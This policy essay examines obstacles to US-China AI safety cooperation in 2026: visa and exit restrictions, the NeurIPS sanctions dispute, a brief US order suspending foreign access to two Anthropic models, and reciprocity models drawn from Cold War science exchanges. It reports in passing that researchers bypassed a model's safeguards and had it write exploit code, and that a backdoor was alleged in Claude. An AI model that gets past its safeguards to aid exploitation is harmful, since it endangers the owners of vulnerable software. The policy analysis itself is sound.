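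In autumn 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese visitors. A State Department notice lists 19 countries, including Iran but not China, whose citizens have been unable to get most visas since January. The department exempts certain diplomatic and official visas from these restrictions, so an Iranian official may be able to enter when an Iranian scientist cannot. Students from all countries must now attend an interview in person. NAFSA, an association of international educators, cites an April press report that consular officers must also ask every applicant for a temporary visa two new questions, like those put to asylum seekers. On 14 September a judge blocked a government rule that would have given F and J visa holders a fixed period of stay, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

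The United States also kept foreign scientists out in the early 1950s, when laws passed in 1950 and 1952 led consulates to refuse or delay visas for people with past or suspected communist ties. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, applied in 1951 to attend a nuclear physics conference in Chicago, but officials neither issued nor refused his visa. In 1954 they refused one to Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate. The policy in the 1950s mainly concerned a person's politics, whereas Proclamation 10043 concerns the institutions a person has worked with. The earlier policy was also less well aimed, since Oliphant and Dirac came from allied countries. But both policies allowed officials to exclude scientists without showing that they had done anything wrong.

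### Permission to leave

Some Chinese AI researchers also need their own government's permission to travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such visits outright. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates this advice to March 2025 and attributes it to worries about data leaks, technology theft and American companies poaching staff.

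By May 2026, the advice had become a requirement, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Certain people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including startup founders, researchers and executives, now needed official approval before any trip abroad. China had long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but extending this to private firms was unusual. In September, Bloomberg reported in Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

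The evidence for the approval requirement is two Bloomberg reports based on unnamed sources. Newspapers in Singapore and India reprinted these reports and The Decoder summarised the first, so their coverage is not independent confirmation. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many employees the rule covers or whether it applies to all their families.

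However, the Chinese government has published related rules. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, describes exit bans, in force since 15 September, on people whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. These rules are separate from the approval requirement, but they make Bloomberg's account more believable because they show that Beijing openly claims the power to stop people from leaving the country on such grounds.

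If the account is right, the requirement is especially harmful to joint findings. Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose people by how important they are to the country, not just by rank or employer, so an engineer who knows what an unreleased model can do is more likely to need approval than a vice-president who handles public relations. Officials also learn of invitations to private meetings and can refuse permission without explanation, so the organisers may never find out whether an invited engineer was too busy or could not get permission. And a participant whose family needs the same authorities' approval to take a holiday has a strong reason to speak carefully in Geneva.

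### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places where AI researchers present new work. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor. An American foundation runs the conference, so it must follow American sanctions law wherever the meeting takes place.

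On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for that year's authors, which said the conference would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool to identify them. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*, the tool covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. It included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Researchers at these organisations and their co-authors appeared to be excluded.

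The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers or do other academic work for NeurIPS, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main scientific association, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). CAST also stopped accepting applications for money to attend, and said it would spend the funds on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics.

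NeurIPS reversed the rule the same day, soon after CAST's statement, according to a news report by Baptista. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and wrote that there was "never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". The rule now applies only to Specially Designated Nationals, a US government list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business, and their affiliates. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that the law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that Americans may not provide to those on the list. The same page wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury. Conference organisers are not sanctions specialists, so an honest mistake is plausible.

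The boycott continued after NeurIPS apologised for its error, which had lasted four days. The Wire China reported that CAST would still not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 as academic achievements when it assessed scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped to select papers in earlier years said that many of his peers would not submit any, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. The boycott was not complete, as NeurIPS still lists people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group among its organisers, though they may have accepted their posts before the dispute. The affiliations on the papers presented in December will be better evidence of Chinese participation.

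### Foreign nationals and two Anthropic models

Researchers who can attend may still lack access to the model they are supposed to discuss. Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

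The order relied on the concept of a "deemed export". Under American export rules, someone who reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in California can be treated as having sent it to the foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers a person who asks a model a question and gets an answer, because the user never sees the model's trained parameters or code. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The article considers this a weak legal argument because the rules do not normally treat the mere possibility of access as a release. It also describes as odd the order's use of a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict foreigners from every country.

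The order's immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the method helped foreign attackers no more than a Chinese model would have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, so others with access to them and the report could check it.

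*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports a broader reason from an unnamed official, who said the government needed time, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own security. That is a reasonable purpose for a temporary halt, but restricting access by nationality was a poor way to achieve it, because it treats a British government tester like a Chinese intelligence officer and does nothing about an American criminal. A wider discussion might have caught this, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

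On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) expressly included the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

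The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it would have stopped any joint test of either model without warning. A group that had fixed its decision rule and tested half its participants would have had to wait without knowing for how long. Researchers using a downloaded open-weight model would not have this problem.

### Security reasons and who is left out

Both governments have real secrets to protect. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas*, cited the theft of American research to increase China's military power. A doctoral student spends years in a laboratory and learns skills that never appear in a paper, so restricting graduate research is easier to justify than restricting conference visits. The proclamation's exemptions also keep it fairly narrow. However, the State Department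 presented it partly as a response to China's actions in Hong Kong, so it was not purely a security measure. China's worry about its engineers is just as understandable. American companies can offer them a lot of money, and one employee who moves abroad can take years of a company's experience with her.

These restrictions are especially harmful to a technical dialogue because governments restrict people for having recent knowledge of important technology, which is also why a dialogue would want them. Proclamation 10043 affects graduate researchers in sensitive fields, the Chinese approval requirement affects people who build leading models, and the June order affected people who were using the newest ones. A retired general or a professor of international relations is much less likely to be affected. Organisers who invite whoever can come will therefore end up with more of the diplomats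 and policy specialists who already dominate the unofficial dialogues.

Some researchers also stay away when no rule requires it. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said he now sees hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint American-Chinese work in AI peaked in 2019, before the proclamation, so visas cannot be the only cause of the decline. The Wire China also mentions the China Initiative, a programme from Trump's first term against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

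Movement between the two countries is also uneven. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. As a result, far more Chinese researchers have worked in American laboratories than Americans have in Chinese ones. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, so entry rules are probably not what keeps most Americans away. Chinese researchers in the United States could be very useful to a joint test because they can read both sides' papers and spot mistranslated instructions, but they are also the most exposed to changes in visa policy.

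### Ways around the barriers

Organisers can move the meeting to a third country, hold it at several sites, meet online, or ask governments to agree in advance on visas for a named delegation. None of these removes every barrier:

| Remedy | American entry visa | Chinese exit approval | Rules on nationality or employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral venue | Not needed | Still needed | Still apply |
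| Several sites | Needed only at an American site | Still needed | Still apply |
| Online meeting | Not needed | Not needed for travel | Still apply |
| Visas for a named delegation | Easier to plan for | Still needed, but governments could settle both together | Still apply unless governments make exceptions |

Unofficial dialogues usually meet in a neutral country, which works well for people who live in China and can get permission to leave. It can be worse for a Chinese doctoral student at an American university, who would have to leave the United States and might not get back in. Chinese company staff may also disagree about which countries are neutral. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States. Meeting in a third country also rules out laboratory visits, which were among the most useful parts of the nuclear exchanges.

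NeurIPS is holding its main December 2026 conference in Sydney and smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris. The organisers asked authors where they would like to present and then assigned each paper to a city. A Chinese author who cannot enter the United States can present in Sydney or Paris, while a foreign student who is afraid to leave the United States can choose Atlanta. But those two authors will not meet, even though they may have the most to tell each other. That loss is tolerable at a conference of tens of thousands of people, but a group of 20 would lose much of the benefit of meeting if it split in two.

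Online meetings require no travel. They are cheap, and a junior engineer can join for an hour instead of being away for a week. However, participants cannot see who else is listening or whether someone is recording, so they will probably be less frank than in a closed room. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so long sessions run into the night for at least one side. A government worried about leaks may object to a video call as much as to a trip abroad. Online work is best suited to comparing the results of parallel tests on open-weight models.

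Visas for a named delegation would help most with delays, because the organisers could fix a date once both governments had approved the list. But each government could strike names from the list, and the delegation would begin to look official. The organisers could not easily replace an engineer who fell ill at the last minute. The visas might also come with conditions, like those that kept the Soviet seismologists out of Nevada in 1986.

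A technical group could do its regular work online and meet at a neutral venue once or twice a year for the discussions that need trust. Engineers who cannot travel could help design the tests and comment on the results in writing, if their employers and governments allow it. The organisers should also record which invited specialists could not take part and, where it is safe, why. A finding on hacking from a group with no current model developers deserves less confidence than its list of signatories suggests, and readers can allow for this only if they know who was missing.

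## Reciprocity: what each side gives and gets

A government that lets its scientists travel and talk usually expects something in return. It may want a return visit for every visit, or only a rough balance over the years. The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished these two expectations in *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986). According to the abstract, specific reciprocity means exchanging items of equal value with a particular partner. Under diffuse reciprocity, the partners define equality less strictly, may deal with a whole group instead of one partner, and depend more on a sense of obligation.

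Reciprocity can be specific, as when two laboratories swap one test result for another on the same day, or diffuse, as when scientists review papers for a journal expecting that somebody will review theirs. Trading item for item guards against a partner who only takes, but the two sides must agree on what each item is worth, and a dispute over one item can stop the whole exchange. Diffuse reciprocity needs only a rough balance, so a channel can survive a year when one side has little to give, but a partner can also take advantage for a long time before anyone is sure of it. Keohane thought neither was a perfect formula for cooperation.

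A later study, *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), treats value and timing as separate questions. This distinction is useful for AI because a laboratory that discovers a hazard cannot expect its partner to have one ready to trade. The partners could insist on equal value but allow each other a year or two to provide it.

It is harder for the two sides to agree on what an exchange is worth than on when it should happen. Governments often demand equal numbers of visits rather than equal value, because visits are easy to count. But ten scientists who visit a leading laboratory may learn far more than ten who visit a weak one.

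### A worked example

Suppose that two laboratories in rival countries each discover one hazard per round, such as a new way to make AI models ignore their safeguards. Telling the other laboratory costs the discloser 3, in staff time and lost advantage. It brings the discloser 1, because the other side's repaired models are less likely to help criminals who might attack its own country. It brings the other side 5. These numbers are invented, but they show what an agreement depends on. The table gives one laboratory's gain in a round:

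| | The other discloses | The other keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| It discloses | +3 | -2 |
| It keeps quiet | +5 | 0 |

A laboratory gets 2 more by keeping quiet, whatever the other laboratory does. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore keep quiet and get nothing, although each would have got 3 if neither had kept quiet.

Repeating the exchange can change the result if each laboratory stops disclosing for good once the other has failed to disclose. A laboratory that defaults gains 2 immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction w of the one before, the later losses add up to 3w/(1 − w). The agreement holds if these losses are at least as large as the gain, which is the case when w is 0.4 or more.

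That fraction includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a laboratory would value a guaranteed next round at 90% of the present one, cooperation is worthwhile only if the channel has at least a 44% chance of surviving. By this measure, two laboratories could cooperate despite considerable political uncertainty.

The two sides could not sustain reciprocal disclosure if both knew which round was the last. Each would keep quiet in that round because the other could not punish it later. Neither would then have a reason to disclose in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Reciprocity in international relations* notes that even a little uncertainty about the other side can make cooperation rational again. Organisers of a dialogue with three years of funding should still try to arrange a successor before the third year.

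A bigger difficulty is that a laboratory that hides a hazard looks the same as one that has found nothing. If a default goes unnoticed for one extra round, the laboratory can collect 5 twice, and the next round must count for at least 63% as much as the present one for cooperation to hold. Ending the exchange for good is also a harsh penalty for what may be a misunderstanding. Real partners can be more forgiving, but this reduces the penalty for cheating.

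### Unequal partners

Now suppose that one laboratory is well ahead, and the weaker laboratory's disclosures are worth only 2 to it. When both disclose, the leader loses 3 by disclosing but gains 1 from its own disclosure and 2 from the weaker laboratory's, for a net gain of zero. It would gain 2 if only the weaker laboratory disclosed. The leader therefore won't disclose, however much it values future rounds, even though the weaker laboratory would gain 3 per round if both did.

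An unequal ratio could make the exchange work. If the weaker side discloses two hazards for each one the leader discloses, the leader gains 2 per round and the weaker side gains 1. The leader then has to value the next round at least 50% as much as the current one. The weaker side has less to lose from a breakdown, so it has to value the next round at least 80% as much. At three for one, the weaker side would lose 1 per round and should refuse. A government that insisted on one for one out of pride would therefore get no exchange. The weaker side could also make up the difference with something else, such as records of accidents.

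If disclosure brings the discloser 4 instead of 1, it gains a net 1 by disclosing, whatever its partner does. It might still hold back in the hope of a concession, but it would forgo that 1 in each round it waited.

### The academies' exchanges from 1959

On 9 July 1959 the American and Soviet academies of sciences signed an agreement to exchange scientists in nearly equal numbers. The text, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), provided for each academy to send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to lecture and see research. It also listed six long research stays in each direction, totalling 32 months per side, and one-month visits by 18 Soviet and 17 American scientists. The academies matched the stipends too, at 5,000 roubles a month for a leading American scientist and $500 for a Soviet one.

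The subjects were less equal, because the Soviet requests would have been more useful to industry and the military. Both sides wanted to study cancer, influenza and organ transplants. The Soviet academy also asked to see the latest American instruments for analysing substances, and work on automatic control, information theory and metallurgy. The Americans asked to study solar physics, the movement of planets, lakes, and conditioned reflexes in primates.

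The governments also bargained across subjects. Moscow prioritized exchanges in technology, and Washington those in culture and information. The National Research Council recounts that the US government often withheld approval for technology exchanges until the Soviet side accepted more of the exchanges Washington wanted. This resembles the remedy in the example, in which a side with less to offer in one field compensates in another.

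In 1977 a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University reviewed what each side had gained from the US-Soviet scientific exchanges. It considered survey responses from more than 100 American participants and found that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, though it expected the balance to even out. It still judged the exchanges worthwhile. The scientific benefits to the United States were substantial, but the panel put more weight on less tangible ones, such as keeping up with Soviet science and widening the international scientific community. It was not very worried about sensitive technology, because the exchanges dealt mainly with basic research.

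The review fits the example only in part. The leader got less science than it gave, but it stayed because it also counted benefits that the quotas did not measure. The American academy was reviewing its own programme, and the respondents had chosen to take part in it, so the findings should be read with some caution. A Soviet survey might have found a different balance.

The programme lasted partly because neither side faced a known last round. Each agreement ran for two years, and the first committed the academies to discuss what would follow. They signed ten more between 1961 and 1979. The academies also avoided the all-or-nothing penalty of the example. After the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the American academy suspended joint workshops from February 1980 until 1985. But it let individual scientists decide about visits, and it started a new dialogue on arms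 control.

Equal quotas limit both sides to the number of visits that the more constrained side can afford or will accept. The academies exchanged 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s, but only 50 by the early 1980s, after cuts at the American agency that paid for the visits. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that a separate exchange for young university scholars did not return to its 1963-64 peak until 1974-75.

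Critics wanted stricter reciprocity. Tsypkin (1986) proposed that Soviet visitors get only as much access to American science as American specialists had to Soviet science. His paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, also called for a committee to assess the risks of each new programme. The critics had some evidence, since a 1982 panel of the American academy found that Moscow had occasionally assigned exchange visitors to collect information outside their agreed fields.

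But equal access is a poor rule for work that is already public. When officials refused visas to Soviet scientists, the proposed American hosts sometimes protested that they would have gained from the visit, because their own results were already published and the Soviet research was largely unknown. Tsypkin's rule makes more sense for unpublished technology, where the host gives something up by granting access.

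### Permissive action links

The best-known case of disclosing without getting anything in return is the American decision to share the idea behind permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The United States had wanted the locks for its own protection. President Kennedy decided in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buy them for all American nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, officials were concerned that an ally might seize a weapon or that somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

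The same devices could make Soviet weapons safer, and an unauthorised Soviet launch might have killed millions of Americans. The Americans had already paid for the research and could safely explain the early designs, so sharing them added little expense or risk and could bring a large benefit even if Moscow gave nothing back. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show that the leader in a technology may share it unilaterally when this serves its own interests.

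However, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes part of the success to earlier contact between the two countries. A lack of such contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. Earlier contact probably matters because the discloser benefits only if the partner uses the information, and an officer might reasonably distrust a lock designed by his enemy. In the example, if the benefit of 4 arises only when the partner acts, it justifies the cost of 3 only if the partner is at least 75% likely to act.

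Washington was also reluctant to help Pakistan because American officials feared that a country with better control of its weapons would keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall danger. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster once he has a seat belt and brakes. The history shows that American leaders expected to gain from sharing the idea with Moscow, but it doesn't prove that the Soviet military used it.

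Hatz notes that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding also draws lessons from this history for proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI". Such a lock would be easier to keep on a closed model than on an open-weight one.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

Researchers anywhere can download most leading Chinese models, but few of the best American ones. By July 2026 Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, add that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They think Chinese access is too sensitive a subject in Washington even to put on the agenda of official talks.

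A Chinese participant can therefore argue that his side already gives more. American testers learn just as much from published Chinese models even though the companies publish them to win users and would do so without any dialogue, so their motive is a weak objection. A stronger one is that publishing a model does not reveal a company's unreleased models, failed tests or accidents, which matter most for a joint finding. Publication can also be a hazard, because both attackers and testers get the model.

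The dispute over whether Chinese companies copy American models makes the balance harder to agree on. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning on the subject, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards.

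If the accusations of distillation are right, American companies have already given a great deal without agreeing to it, and some Americans will see any further sharing as a reward for the copying. But distillation needs a very large number of answers from a model. Discussing test results does not supply them, and cancelling the discussions would not stop the copying. Controlling access to the models would be a better way to deal with it.

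Reciprocity can also mean returning harm, and Xiao worries about a cycle of retaliation. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. That would help the talks, but either side could also use a meeting to postpone a penalty it deserved.

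### Who should disclose first?

In late summer 2026, a post from CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, set out conditions for the official talks. It argued that the United States should investigate its own AI companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks. Many observers took the post as a signal from Beijing.

The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met this condition already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law requires outside audits of the most advanced models. This assessment is too generous, because the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028 and the think tank itself complains that the federal government keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret. The Chinese demand is also one-sided, because the post did not offer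 comparable disclosures about Chinese companies.

*Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that whoever moves first in an exchange has to trust the other side and risks being exploited. In the example, a laboratory that discloses first is worse off by 2 until its partner responds. Splitting the disclosure into ten equal parts, each answered before the next, would reduce that exposure to 0.2. The two sides could also exchange sealed results simultaneously. Or the Americans could begin with information they already have domestic reasons to publish, such as the findings of an accident investigation. The Center for American Progress suggests opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

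MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the question by not bargaining. Each side would describe its own tests and safeguards, without making anything depend on what the other does. They contrast this with the approach of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants talks to aim for agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is a good way to start, because many exchanges about testing methods require each side to give up little. It works less well for disclosures that give up a lot, which neither side will make without expecting something back. If one delegation only listened, the other would presumably stop sharing too, so each side would still expect a rough balance even without a formal deal.

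### Does talking help a rival?

RAND's commentary makes the most detailed American case for caution. Like IAPS, RAND is concerned that safety research can make AI more capable. For example, studies of how models work internally have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. More reliable AI might also encourage the Chinese military to use it in more places, some of them dangerous. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods themselves, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

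The Center for American Progress nevertheless recommends publishing research on keeping AI under control even if China does not reciprocate. Chinese companies might build the methods into models that people download worldwide, which would make everyone safer, including Americans. The same argument applies to sharing permissive action links, and it is strongest for methods that restrain a model without making it more capable.

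Warnings about dangerous capabilities vary in the same way. A virus can cross borders, so an American laboratory that warns a Chinese developer that a model helps novices make one also protects Americans, provided the developer acts on the warning. For an open-weight developer, acting might mean delaying or cancelling a release, which it may be unwilling to do on a rival's word. The other country's hackers could use a new hacking method at once, so it is more appropriate to share the method under specific reciprocity or to say only that the capability exists.

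RAND also gives a reason to think the Chinese side has more to offer than a comparison of models suggests. By January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design it. China's experience of which reports are useful could make up for less advanced test results and would reveal little about either side's best models.

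The other reply to the critics is that talks inform both sides. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She argues that the United States learns through dialogue where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has succeeded or failed. The 1977 review supports her, since Americans valued the Soviet exchanges partly for this kind of knowledge. So does the later exchange with China's nuclear laboratories, from which the Americans learned a good deal about Chinese test sites before it ended in 1999.

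Chu goes further and asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptical members of Congress, but Chinese officials who read it have good reason to send people who know little or will say little, so an exchange justified mainly as intelligence gathering is likely to produce less intelligence. The participants could limit this problem by agreeing beforehand which results each side may report to its government, and by studying hazards that both would want the other to fix.
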